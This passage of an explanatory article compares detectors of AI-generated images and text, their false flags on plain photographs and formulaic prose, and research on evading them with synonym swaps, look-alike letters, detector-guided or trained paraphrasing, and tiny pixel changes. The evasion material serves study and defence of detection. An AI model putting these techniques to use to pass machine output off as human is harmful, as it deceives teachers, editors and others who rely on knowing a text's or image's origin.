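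Image detectors therefore use substitutes. One approach flags images that a generator can reproduce too easily, and the other flags images that a model of real photographs predicts poorly. The first may wrongly flag plain photographs, and the second may wrongly flag unusual ones.

### AEROBLADE: how well a generator can copy the image

Many diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, save computing time by working on a compressed form of the picture called a latent. Each comes with an autoencoder, made up of an encoder that compresses an image into a latent and a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. Every picture from such a model came out of its decoder, so the same autoencoder should compress and restore it with little loss. A photograph usually contains details that the decoder can't quite produce.

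Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, turned this into a detector. It encodes the image, decodes the latent, and measures the difference between the original and the copy, known as the reconstruction error. Nobody knows in advance which generator might have made the image, so AEROBLADE repeats this with the autoencoders of several generators and keeps the smallest error:

score = minimum over autoencoders of distance(image, decoder(encoder(image))).

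AEROBLADE measures the distance between the two pictures with LPIPS, a method that feeds both to an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses. A low score suggests that a machine made the image. Comparing the pixels directly worked much less well.

In an invented example, three autoencoders reconstruct a street photograph with errors of 0.031, 0.034 and 0.038, and a generated street scene with errors of 0.026, 0.007 and 0.029. Each image's score is its lowest error, so the photograph scores 0.031 and the generated scene 0.007, and a threshold of 0.015 separates them. Without the second autoencoder, the generated scene would score 0.026 and be classified as a photograph.

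Ricker and colleagues tested AEROBLADE on 1,000 real images from the web and 1,000 from each of seven generators: three versions of Stable Diffusion, three of Midjourney, and Kandinsky 2.1. It reached a mean average precision of 0.992. Average precision is the share of flags that are correct, averaged over thresholds that catch increasing shares of the generated images. With equal numbers of real and generated images, guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the real images, AEROBLADE caught between 96.3% and 99.9% of each generator's pictures. That was impressive in 2024 for a method that needs no training, but flagging 5% of real images would mean many wrong accusations.

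The result also depends on having a suitable autoencoder. When Ricker and colleagues used only Kandinsky's autoencoder, average precision on Stable Diffusion 1.1's pictures fell to 0.543. Midjourney keeps its autoencoder private, but Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder reconstructed Midjourney's pictures so well that the two autoencoders are probably similar. When Cozzolino and colleagues tested AEROBLADE on 30 sets of generated images, many from generators that don't use this kind of autoencoder, its average AUROC was 0.712.

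### Testing for a local peak

AEROBLADE uses only the autoencoder, not the diffusion steps. *Manifold Induced Biases for Zero-shot and Few-shot Detection of Generated Images* (Brokman, Giloni and colleagues, 2025) uses those steps in a test much like DetectGPT's, which compares a text with slightly changed versions of itself. A diffusion model doesn't directly give the probability of an image, but when it removes noise from an image, the change it makes points roughly towards more probable images.

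The detector makes 64 altered copies of the image, all at the same distance from the original, and finds the uphill direction at each. If the original sits at a peak, all these directions point back towards it. In one dimension, there would be one copy to the left of the original and one to the right:

| Position of the original | Uphill from the left copy | Uphill from the right copy | Average agreement |
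|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | towards the original (+1) | towards the original (+1) | 1 |
| Steady slope | towards the original (+1) | away from it (−1) | 0 |
| Valley | away from it (−1) | away from it (−1) | −1 |

The score rises with this agreement and falls as the surroundings get steeper, because the area near a peak is fairly flat. Another term measures whether the model's predictions are biased towards the image itself.

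Brokman and colleagues expect generated images to lie near peaks because generation is a noisy climb toward higher probability. They confirmed this with a small diffusion model trained on two-dimensional data, but the result may not apply to pictures. A random sample often lands near a peak in two dimensions but usually doesn't in thousands, for the same reason that 100 flips of the biased coin almost never give 100 heads.

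The researchers tested the detector on 100,000 real images and 100,000 from 20 generators. Its average AUROC was 0.835, compared with 0.444 for AEROBLADE. With a threshold set on 1,000 real images, it classified 74.1% of images correctly. The AEROBLADE figure may be inverted, because the paper says that real images should have the *lower* reconstruction error under that method. If the researchers scored it that way, the correct value would be 0.556, which is still close to guessing.

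If generated images sit at peaks, the method should work best on pictures by its own reference model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Debiased Reconstruction-based Framework for Training-Free Detection of AI-Generated Images*, ran the published code and got an AUROC of only 0.663 on that model's pictures, but 0.927 on pictures by BigGAN, an older generator of a different kind. The score separates some generated images from photographs, but the peaks may not be the reason. Brokman and colleagues themselves say that no comprehensive theory explains why the method works on other generators.

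### ZED: how far an image departs from photographs

ZED, a detector by Cozzolino and colleagues, uses a reference model trained only on real images. The model is a lossless compressor, a program that shrinks image files without changing any pixel. It predicts each pixel and uses fewer bits to store those it predicted well, so the number of bits a pixel takes is its surprise, just as for tokens.

ZED first shrinks the image three times, each time replacing every block of four pixels with their average. The compressor then works back up, predicting each larger version from the smaller one. For every pixel, it gives a probability to each of 256 possible values. The average surprise of the actual values is the actual coding cost, and the average entropy of the predictions is the expected one. The basic score is

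gap = actual coding cost − expected coding cost.

Some subjects cost more to store than others, whoever made the picture. Cozzolino and colleagues give the example of a blue sky and a crowd. With invented costs in bits per pixel, the four cases might look like this:

| Image | Actual cost | Expected cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a blue sky | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Generated blue sky | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
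| Photograph of a crowd | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Generated crowd | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.7 |

The photograph of the crowd looks more suspicious than the generated sky if we score each image only by the number of bits it actually takes to encode. Scoring by the gap between the actual and expected number of bits ranks both generated images above both photographs.

Fast-DetectGPT makes the same comparison for text, but it flags text that is less surprising than expected, whereas ZED flags images that are more surprising than expected. The reference models probably explain the difference. Fast-DetectGPT scores text with a close relative of the model that may have written it. ZED's compressor was trained only on real images and works quite differently from a diffusion model, so it needs extra bits to encode a generator's small errors in fine detail. It fits this explanation that the gap between actual and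 expected surprise was much more informative at full resolution than in the shrunken versions.

Pictures by GLIDE, an early OpenAI diffusion model, often deviate in the other direction, taking fewer bits to encode than expected. In one comparison with high-quality photographs, the gap between actual and expected bits had an AUROC of 0.232 on GLIDE's pictures. When Cozzolino and colleagues ignored the gap's sign and used only its size, the AUROC rose to 0.894. But the same change lowered the AUROC on Adobe Firefly's pictures from 0.736 to 0.412. Ignoring the sign also exposes more photographers to false flags, because a photograph that is more predictable than expected becomes suspect too.

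The best of the four versions they tried measures how much the gap changes between the half-size and full-size images, again ignoring the sign. Its average AUROC over the 30 test sets was 0.900, slightly above the 0.894 of the best of the trained detectors in the comparison. They compared the four versions on the test images, so 0.900 is a little optimistic.

How surprising an image scores depends on the photographs used to train the compressor. When Cozzolino and colleagues trained it on the Open Images collection, ZED did well if the real test images came from LAION but badly if they came from ImageNet. They trained the final version on a third collection, including JPEG-compressed copies, but warn that the scores may still be unreliable for highly compressed or resized images, which are common on the web.

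### Plain photographs

Detectors based on reconstruction error are less reliable on photographs with little in them, much as text detectors are less reliable on predictable writing. Ricker and colleagues cut images into small patches and estimated each patch's complexity from its file size after compression. In real images, the reconstruction error rose with complexity, so a patch of plain wall was much easier to reconstruct than a patch full of detail. Complexity mattered much less in generated images, so detailed patches separate the two groups well but plain ones don't.

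Ricker and colleagues note that this overlap makes generated logos harder to catch, but argue that these do less harm than realistic fakes. The overlap also affects people with genuine plain images, because a threshold high enough to catch a generated logo may also flag a human designer's logo.

In *HFI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) examined AEROBLADE's worst mistakes. The ten photographs with the lowest reconstruction errors had simple backgrounds and an average error of 0.003. The ten Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures with the highest errors averaged 0.029, even though the detector used that generator's own autoencoder. Any threshold high enough to catch those ten pictures would also flag the ten photographs.

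In a later experiment, Choi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the background. They took 1,100 photographs of jack-o'-lanterns, blacked out everything behind the pumpkins, and compared the results with 1,100 generated pictures of the same subject. The pumpkins were still real, but the reconstruction errors were now about as low as those of the generated pictures. The edit is artificial, though online sellers make a similar one when they cut a product out of its background.

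### How HFI and RDD correct for plainness

HFI, the detector in the 2024 paper, subtracts the reconstruction error of a slightly blurred copy:

HFI score = error of the image − error of its blurred copy.

Blurring hardly changes a plain background, so the background contributes about equally to both terms and mostly cancels out. But blurring does remove fine detail, the part of a photograph that autoencoders restore worst. A low score again suggests that a machine made the image.

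For the ten generated pictures that were hardest for AEROBLADE, the average score fell from 0.029 to −0.011 with HFI, so their blurred copies had errors of about 0.040. HFI separated most of these pictures from the plain photographs by lowering their scores. The plain photographs still scored lower than other photographs, so they remain closer to the threshold, and their owners have less margin against a false flag.

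On GenImage, a benchmark with ImageNet photographs and pictures by eight generators, HFI raised the mean average precision from AEROBLADE's 0.935 to 0.977. About four-fifths of the gain came from ADM and VQDM, the two generators on which AEROBLADE had done worst; AEROBLADE already scored 0.983 or above on the other six. On pictures by DALL·E 2, which is not one of the eight, HFI scored only slightly higher than AEROBLADE, 0.425 against 0.418. HFI also did worse when Choi and colleagues compressed the images heavily.

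RDD, the 2026 detector, adds a second correction. It computes the HFI score for the image and for a copy rotated by 90 degrees, then subtracts half the copy's score from the original's. Rotation doesn't change how plain a background is, but it tends to make a generated picture harder to restore, while a photograph's error changes less.

RDD combines this result with a second test, in which a low error suggests a photograph instead of a generated image. It adds a little noise to the latent and measures how accurately the diffusion model predicts that noise. The model learned from latents of real images, so its errors should be smaller on photographs than on pictures by unrelated generators. Latents containing larger values also had lower errors, regardless of the image's source, so RDD corrects for this by comparing each latent with a rotated copy. It then multiplies the image score, based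 on how easily the autoencoder restores the image, by the square of this latent score.

The AUROC of each part shows where the improvement came from. LSUN-Bedroom is a benchmark of bedroom pictures, mostly by older kinds of generator:

| Score | GenImage | LSUN-Bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.902 | 0.476 |
| Reconstruction error, corrected for background | 0.969 | 0.464 |
| Noise-prediction error | 0.408 | 0.666 |
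| Noise-prediction error, corrected by rotation | 0.667 | 0.963 |
| RDD (both corrected scores) | 0.981 | 0.940 |

On GenImage, most of the gain came from correcting for the background. AEROBLADE itself scored 0.932 there, somewhat better than the plain reconstruction error in the first row. On the bedrooms, the correction didn't help, and the latent score alone did better than the combination. Someone who knows nothing about the generator can't choose between the scores in advance, which is the argument for using both. But AUROC averages over all photographs, so we can't tell, even from 0.981, how many plain photographs a working threshold would still flag.

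Other researchers cancel the effect of plainness differently. In *Revisiting Reconstruction-based AI-generated Image Detection*, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trace errors to simple structures and regular textures. Their detector, ReGap, edits the image with a generator, for instance by inserting an object or repainting part of it, and measures how the reconstruction error changes. The error tends to fall for a photograph, because the autoencoder reconstructs the new material better than what it replaced, and to rise for a generated picture. In *AEDR*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the image twice and divide one error by the other, adjusting for how uniform the image is. They use the result to work out which generator made the picture.

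Unusually, ReGap comes with a rule that its threshold must let 95% of real images pass. On GenImage this gave an average accuracy of 86.1%, compared with 81.4% for AEROBLADE. With equal numbers of real and generated images, that means ReGap caught about 77% of the generated ones. It would also wrongly flag 50 of every 1,000 photographs, and the rule doesn't prevent most of those 50 from being plain ones.

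### Drawings, phone photographs and compressed files

Most of the real images in these tests are photographs, so the error rates may not apply to human illustration. A cartoon with large areas of even colour should be easy for an autoencoder to restore, which would give it a low AEROBLADE score and could get it flagged as generated. ZED could also flag the cartoon, but for being unlike the photographs its compressor mainly learned from. AEROBLADE would be less likely to flag a detailed oil painting, though ZED still might. These predictions are based on how the scores work, not on measured error rates for art.

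Phone photographs raise a similar concern because many phones smooth away noise or blur the background before saving a picture. Choi and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders lose more fine detail from real images than from generated ones, and concluded that filtering out that detail makes real images easier to reconstruct. A phone's smoothing might therefore lower a photograph's reconstruction error, though a laboratory filter only roughly approximates a phone's software.

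Some phone edits do add machine-made material. Removing a passer-by with a generative tool, for example, leaves a picture that is partly generated, much like an essay that AI has polished. AEROBLADE can map the error across an image. When Ricker and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to fill rectangles in real photographs, the filled areas showed up as patches of low error, most clearly in detailed surroundings. The map is harder to interpret in plain parts of a picture, because a genuine patch of clear sky also has a low error.

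Compression can mislead a detector when real and generated training images are compressed differently. The detector DIRE is trained on images of the difference between a picture and its reconstruction. Ricker and colleagues found that it classified almost everything, real or generated, as generated. They suspect that DIRE's developers had saved the difference images for real photographs as JPEGs and those for generated pictures in a lossless format. DIRE would then have learned to treat the absence of JPEG compression as a sign of a machine, much as the Czech text detector had treated non-breaking spaces as a sign of a person.

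When researchers compress photographs and generated pictures equally, the effect is usually smaller. JPEG compression lowered the AUROC of the local-peak method by about 3.5%. But a photographer can't tell from a fall in AUROC whether compressed photographs are more likely to be flagged, because AUROC would also fall if generated pictures became harder to catch.

### Complexity and resolution

Trained detectors can also struggle with simple images, for a different reason. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) trained a separate diffusion model on each of 19 image collections, then trained detectors to recognise each model's output. They measured a collection's complexity by how much lossless compression shrank its files. Detection was hardest for very simple and very complex collections and easiest for those in between.

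Their explanation is that a generator can learn a simple collection, such as handwritten digits, almost perfectly, which leaves the detector few errors to find. The generator makes more mistakes on a very varied collection, but these are hard to tell from ordinary variety. Larger detectors did better on the complex collections, so some of the difficulty came from the detectors' limited capacity. On the simple collections, a larger detector can help only if the generator has left some errors. If the generated images matched the real ones exactly, no detector could do better than always guessing the more common class.

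The images in this experiment were only 32 pixels wide and high, far smaller than a phone photograph. In a further test on medical scans, detection improved as image width increased from 32 to 128 pixels. The study reports overall accuracy, which doesn't show how many errors were real images wrongly flagged and how many were generated images missed.

In *REALIS* (2026), a more recent dataset for testing image detectors, the images with the highest resolutions were, by contrast, harder to classify. Detectors missed many more of the generated ones, while false positives stayed relatively low. The two results are compatible, since Aczel and colleagues enlarged one kind of image within a small range, while *REALIS* compares different images that may also differ in subject. At the usual threshold of 0.5, real images with more faces had fewer false positives, so people who photograph objects or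 landscapes may be at more risk of being wrongly flagged than those who photograph groups. The choice of generator affected detection more than content did. Pictures by Kandinsky 5 were difficult to detect across all the kinds of content, while those by a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 were comparatively easy.

### Where to put the threshold

A detector's usual threshold can be wrong for a generator it has never seen. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, found that trained detectors often classify pictures by new generators as real, even when they score those pictures higher than photographs. The detector's raw score is the logarithm of the odds that an image is generated, so the default threshold of 50% corresponds to a raw score of 0. If photographs score around −8 and a new generator's pictures around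 −3, the detector misses all the generated pictures until someone moves the threshold to about −5, which needs no retraining.

Yang and colleagues find the new threshold from a small sample of images, with or without labels. With labels, they choose the value that minimises

share of real images flagged + share of generated images missed.

This gives the two errors equal weight. A threshold that flags 8% of photographs and misses 2% of generated pictures (10% in total) would rank above one that flags 1% and misses 10% (11% in total), although most photographers would prefer the second. The policy cap that Jabarian and Imas propose for text would avoid this problem by fixing the acceptable share of false flags first. Without labels, the method has to estimate the boundary from the distribution of scores, which seems risky if a sample contains few or no generated images.

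Detectors based on reconstruction error don't come with a threshold, as Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) note in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, a study mainly of deliberately altered images. The detectors' scores shift from one dataset to another, and the scores of real and generated images often overlap. Cozzolino and colleagues report that a single threshold worked nearly as well as possible for ZED across all their collections of real photographs, but not for the other leading methods they compared.

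Newer generators also make AEROBLADE's rule of keeping the smallest error less reliable. Demchenko and colleagues found that combining several autoencoders sometimes worked less well than using the best one alone. They suggest this is because the autoencoders of Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 restore images in general more accurately. Suppose three older autoencoders restore a real photograph with errors of 0.020, 0.022 and 0.024, and the detector flags anything below 0.015. Adding a newer autoencoder with an error of 0.012 would get the photograph flagged. Each new autoencoder can lower the smallest error but never raise it, so anyone who adds one needs to check the threshold again on real photographs, including plain ones.

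## How added noise defeats these detectors

These detectors treat predictability as evidence that a machine wrote a text, so anything that makes the text less predictable weakens that evidence. *Detecting Machine-Generated Long-Form Content with Latent-Space Variables* (2024) lists several things that can shift a text's probabilities and break the assumption behind likelihood detectors, including changed sampling settings, different prompts and deliberate attacks. Someone who can make a text less predictable without spoiling it can avoid a flag, often without knowing which detector will check it.

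### What a few unlikely words do to the score

The three-option example shows how few changes this can take. Suppose that a 100-token passage takes the first option (probability 0.7) 85 times, the second (0.2) 10 times and the third (0.1) 5 times. Its Fast-DetectGPT score is 3.2, about the average for machine-written news. Someone then swaps some of the first options for third ones. Each swap makes one token seven times less likely, which lowers the log-likelihood by ln 7, or 1.95. The standard deviation stays at 7.03, because it depends on the model's predictions and not on the words chosen, so each swap lowers the score by 0.28. If both of Binoculars' models give the same probabilities, its ratio changes too:

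| Tokens swapped | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 12 | −0.2 | 1.01 |

Human texts score around 0 on Fast-DetectGPT and around 1 on Binoculars, so after 12 swaps the passage scores like human text on both. Binoculars would stop flagging it after eight swaps, since its threshold is 0.901. Rarer words have a larger effect. Replacing a first option with a word that has a probability of 0.1% would lower the Fast-DetectGPT score by about 0.9, so four such swaps would be enough.

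This calculation assumes the other 88 tokens are unaffected. In a real text, each new word becomes part of the context for the words after it. A word that fits will barely change later predictions, but one that doesn't can make the rest of the sentence harder to predict. That raises both the entropy and the surprise, so the net effect on the score is less certain.

### Changed sampling settings

In tests by Dubois and colleagues, some settings weakened Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT without producing nonsense. One rule removed only extremely unlikely tokens. Its output had about as varied a vocabulary as human writing and a perplexity of 17.4, compared with 14.3 for the human texts. On this output, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.77 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.78, well below their results at a temperature of 0.7.

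People who run an open model can choose such settings freely, but users of commercial models often can't. GPT-6-Luna, a 2026 model, doesn't accept a temperature setting, according to *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026). Its users would have to change the prompt or edit the text afterwards.

### Misspellings, synonyms and look-alike letters

La Cava and Tagarelli tested their shuffling detector, Luminol, and its two main rivals on machine texts altered in 11 ways. The table gives the share of machine texts that each detector missed, for some of these alterations:

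| Alteration | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Luminol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Misspellings | 0.7% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| Paraphrase | 13.8% | 17.1% | 18.7% |
| Synonyms | 70.3% | 73.4% | 31.6% |
| Invisible characters | 40.8% | 96.6% | 0.2% |
| Look-alike letters | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.6% |

Misspellings made almost no difference, perhaps because there were too few of them to outweigh the rest of the text. This suggests that writers who add small mistakes to look human gain little from it. Replacing words with synonyms was much more effective, probably because a synonym is often less predictable than the original word.

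Replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets leaves a word looking the same to a reader, but the reference model receives a string of rare tokens and assigns each a very low probability. Software can convert the letters back before scoring, so this trick mainly defeats detectors that skip that step. When Xu and colleagues tested it, it slightly raised Pangram's estimate of the probability that the text was human-written and had little effect on GPTZero's.

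### A request for literary language

In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answer the essay questions on a common US college application. This produced 31 usable essays, and the best of the seven detectors they tested caught all of them. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to rewrite the essays in more literary language. The essays' perplexity rose, and no detector caught more than four of them (13%).

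They repeated the experiment with scientific abstracts that ChatGPT wrote from the titles of 145 student projects. The best detection rate fell from 68% to 28% when they asked ChatGPT to rewrite the abstracts in more advanced technical language. These results are now dated, but they showed that someone with no technical skill could make the text unpredictable enough to usually evade detection by asking the same chatbot for a rewrite.

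### Paraphrase can help the detector

Paraphrasing by a machine doesn't always make text less predictable, because it replaces one set of machine word choices with another. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B paraphrase 2,000 machine texts, many of them by older models. In a sample of 100, average perplexity fell from 14.9 to 9.3. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on the full set rose from 0.67 to 0.87, so the paraphrases were easier to tell from human writing than the originals.

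Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, got the opposite result with a plain paraphrase of texts from the same benchmark. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.59. The difference may be because their paraphrases were only slightly more predictable than the originals, with a perplexity of 24.6 under GPT-2 compared with 26.7. Such paraphrasing may disturb the evidence in the original text without adding the new evidence that very predictable prose gives the detector.

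Cheng and colleagues then used a detector's scores to guide the paraphrase towards wording that the detector rated as more human. With OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector as the guide, the share of machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by an average of 88% across eight detectors. Fast-DetectGPT's share fell from 32.3% to 0.3%. The guided paraphrases had an average perplexity of 14.3, close to the human texts' 15.0. GPT-4o rated their quality at 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.75 for the unguided paraphrases, so most of the texts remained usable.

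### Models trained to score as human

Ranganath and Ramesh went further and trained a small open model to write paraphrases that two detectors would score as human. They tested it on 14,656 machine texts, using those two detectors and two others. At a 1% false positive rate, the detectors caught these shares:

| Detector | Used in training | Original texts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | yes | 20.3% | 0.2% |
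| Fast-DetectGPT | yes | 38.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | no | 36.7% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | no | 84.3% | 8.9% |

The average fell from 45.0% to 2.4%, but the writing got worse. A language model rated the paraphrases 2.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.8 for plain ones. The average score on a test of whether the original and the paraphrase implied each other was 0.32, compared with 0.97 for plain paraphrases.

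The paraphrases were also less predictable than human writing, with a perplexity of 149. Binoculars' AUROC on them was 0.055, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A reader who saw the scores could have recognised that the paraphrases were too unpredictable to be ordinary human writing.

This model was less effective against commercial detectors. Xu and colleagues found that it did little to evade GPTZero or Pangram. Their own method, however, evaded both. It lightly retrains a base model to paraphrase text, then applies it up to ten times. In their main example, a news story about the police, both detectors gave the original a 0% probability of being human-written and the tenth version 100%. The method failed when they retrained GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI's service, perhaps because the service preserves more of the assistant's usual style. *HLPD* (2025) reports that another approach,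 using four rounds of rewriting, cut GPTZero's AI score by 74%. The commercial rewriting tools discussed earlier had mixed success.

Text can sometimes evade detection without becoming less predictable. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes a model that its developers trained against a detector from an earlier competition. The model learned to evade detection by simplifying its language. Simple language is usually easier to predict, so the same change could make the text easier to catch with a perplexity threshold. Training against a detector teaches a model to exploit that detector's weaknesses, which may have little to do with predictability if the detector learned from examples.

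### Why evasion carries over

In the worked example, the same swaps defeated both Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, because both compare a text's actual surprise with its expected surprise under a model. Dubois and colleagues tested real texts across 37 sampling settings and found that the AUROC of both detectors fell as the entropy of the text rose, with correlations of −0.91 for Binoculars and −0.94 for Fast-DetectGPT. A person who evades one detector has therefore usually evaded the other.

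It is less obvious why evasion should carry over to trained detectors. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers who want few false positives all have to model how people write. Changes that make a text score as more human on one good detector should then do the same on the others. This explains why guidance from any of four trained detectors worked against all the rest, but later studies found less carry-over than it predicts. The trained paraphraser that cut Binoculars' detection rate to almost zero left MAGE's at 8.9% and had little success against GPTZero and Pangram. Detectors that use more features of a text seem to share fewer weaknesses with the simple ones.

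### Barely visible changes to images

For image detectors that measure reconstruction error, a small change that the autoencoder can't reproduce is the equivalent of an unlikely word. The generated street scene described earlier had an error of 0.007, below the threshold of 0.015. If slight changes to its pixels raised the error to 0.03, the detector would classify it as a photograph. Each colour value in an ordinary image file runs from 0 to 255, so an attacker can alter every pixel by a few steps without changing the picture much.

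*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, April 2026) tested AEROBLADE, DIRE and LaRE² this way. DIRE reconstructs the picture through the full diffusion process, and LaRE² measures errors in the latent. For each of four generators, the researchers used 5,000 generated images and 5,000 photographs, and changed no colour value by more than 8 steps. When they knew which detector they were attacking, its accuracy fell to nearly 0%.

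The detectors did worse than guessing because the photographs were altered as well as the generated pictures, and the detectors got both wrong. Someone could therefore use the same method to make a detector label another person's genuine photograph as generated.

When the attackers knew neither the detection method nor the generator used to train the detector, accuracy fell to about 50%. The detectors had mostly put every image in the same category. A detector that does this either passes all the fakes as photographs or flags every altered photograph as generated.

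In August 2026, Demchenko and colleagues tested two attacks on AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD. They altered only the generated pictures, as someone trying to pass one off as real would. They used 100 photographs and 300 pictures by Midjourney 5, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Changes of 3 or 4 steps generally lowered the AUROC to 0.5 or below, though RDD was slightly more resistant than the other two. The more effective attack also left more noticeable traces.

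Lightly compressing or blurring the altered pictures, as a website might, weakened the attack slightly. Heavier compression didn't help the detectors, because it also removed the detail they needed to tell photographs from generated pictures.

Demchenko and colleagues often computed the changes for one autoencoder and ran the detector with another, and detection still fell. All these methods rely on generated pictures being easy to restore, so a change that makes a picture hard to restore affects them all. ZED instead flags images that are more surprising than expected, so added noise might make it more likely to flag a picture, though neither study tested this.

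### Retraining on altered work

One way to counter this is to train detectors on altered text. Dubois and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on output from all their sampling settings, and it was at least 95% accurate on every setting. For zero-shot detectors, they tried a reference model that averaged over all the settings, but it barely helped. On text generated at a temperature of 1.1, it raised Binoculars' AUROC only from 0.02 to 0.03.

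Retraining made the classifier robust to changes in the machine text, but it still did poorly when the human text came from an unfamiliar source. When the researchers replaced the human news articles in the test with articles from another source, its accuracy dropped to 72%. If half the texts in the test were human and the classifier still caught nearly all the machine ones, it must have flagged about half of the human articles as machine-written.

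Developers can also include paraphrases in a detector's training, as they did when they trained RADAR against a paraphraser. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, plain paraphrasing made machine text easier for RADAR to recognise. But guided paraphrasing cut the share of machine text it caught at a 1% false positive rate from 12.4% to between 3% and 8%, depending on the guide.

Retraining had mixed results on images. Jiang and colleagues trained DIRE on altered pictures, but its accuracy under attack stayed between 0% and 3.4%. LaRE² reached 90% on Flux pictures but only 23% to 39% on pictures from the other three generators. The researchers attribute the difference to the small size of the reconstruction errors that DIRE relies on. The attack changed those errors by about 90% of their size, which left little for retraining to recover.

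They also tried cleaning the images with a diffusion model before scoring them. This removed the reconstruction errors along with the attack, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 63% for DIRE, 51% for LaRE² and 54% for AEROBLADE.

### Scores that resist small edits

Luminol missed far fewer texts altered with synonyms, look-alike letters or invisible characters than its two rivals did, but it did slightly worse than both on paraphrases. La Cava and Tagarelli credit the shuffling for the improvement, since small edits affect both the original and the shuffled copy. However, Luminol caught more of the texts with look-alike letters than of the unaltered ones, so it may simply label any text with odd characters as machine-written. The test altered only machine-written texts, so it doesn't show how Luminol would treat a human-written essay that picked up odd characters when its writer copied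 it from a PDF.

Dubois and colleagues suggest a second threshold to flag overly surprising text. It would catch many of the paraphrases from Ranganath and Ramesh's trained model, but it would also put a new group of people at risk of being flagged. Learners who make many mistakes can write unusually surprising text, as the Czech essays showed. The threshold wouldn't help against the guided paraphrases, since their perplexity was about the same as that of human writing.

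RDD's second score works in a similar way for images. Altered pictures differ more from what the diffusion model has learned, so it predicts the added noise less accurately, and the score separated them from photographs better as the changes grew larger. This clearly reduced the effect of the weaker attack but helped much less against the stronger one. Demchenko and colleagues tested it on only 100 Midjourney pictures.

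A detector can also work without measuring predictability. Wang and colleagues asked Jev, a general-purpose model that returns a probability for each possible answer, who had written a set of passages. The human passages came from US federal agencies. The machine versions had the same content, and a rewriting tool had disguised them. Jev had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.69 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.65 for Binoculars. But at a threshold of 0.5, it misclassified 24% of the human originals as machine-written.

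### Checking what the rewrite damaged

Adding noise to disguise a text can also damage its content. Wang and colleagues compared 33 machine-written texts with rewrites by 11 commercial "humanizers", tools sold to make machine text pass as human. Twenty of the texts contained numbers, dates, names or quoted phrases. Depending on the tool, the rewrites changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts. Many of the changes were harmless rewordings of sample phrases in quotation marks. Counting only numbers and names, the range was 11% to 58%.

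The program that found these changes wrongly counted "two decades" as altered when a tool changed it to "twenty years". It also missed a change from resting two or three days before an event to taking it easy the day before.

Overall ratings of meaning can miss such damage. After Xu and colleagues rewrote the police story ten times, the date of one incident had changed from 2016 to November 2018, but the language model that judged the rewrite still gave it 9 out of 10 for keeping the meaning.

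A teacher or editor usually has only the rewrite and can't compare it with the original. They can still check its dates, names and quotations against the sources, and errors there matter regardless of who wrote the text. But finding no errors is little evidence that the text wasn't run through a rewriting tool. Tools that evaded detection better tended to preserve fewer details, though the relationship was too uncertain to rely on, and one open rewriting tool kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in the federal texts.

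### Who knows that noise is needed

A person who submits machine writing as their own has a reason to learn about detectors, and can test a draft and change it until it passes. Most people who write plainly don't know that their writing could be flagged as machine output, except for the students who now check their own work in advance.

Evasion therefore changes who gets flagged. Take the earlier example of a university with 1,000 machine-written essays among 10,000, where the detector made 900 correct flags and 90 wrong ones. Suppose that some of the students who submit machine writing start using a tool that lowers their chance of being caught to 2.4%, the average that Ranganath and Ramesh measured:

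| Machine-written essays disguised | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| Half | 462 | 90 | 16% |
| All | 24 | 90 | 79% |

The number of honest students flagged stays at 90 throughout, but an accusation becomes much more likely to be wrong. A university won't notice the change if it assumes its detector is as reliable as it was in tests on unaltered text.

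These detectors can also rate machine text as more human than an honest writer's, even when nobody is trying to evade them. Wang and colleagues took 38 passages from news items published in 2026 by a US standards agency and from Federal Reserve speeches and press releases. They had GPT-6-Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite rewrite the passages in a stereotypical AI style. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.37 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.39, so both tended to rate the officials' own prose as more machine-like than the rewrites. The researchers don't know why, the sample is small, and some of the officials may have used AI themselves. But official prose is often formulaic, and these detectors can't distinguish a careful civil servant's writing from a machine's by its predictability.

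Liang and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that learners of English might need AI to enrich their vocabulary to avoid being mistaken for AI. That could now backfire, because a learner who has a chatbot improve an essay risks a flag from a trained detector, as the reworded abstracts showed. Leaving a plain essay alone still risks a flag from a detector based on perplexity.

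## Judging an AI agent's reasoning and actions by how usual they look

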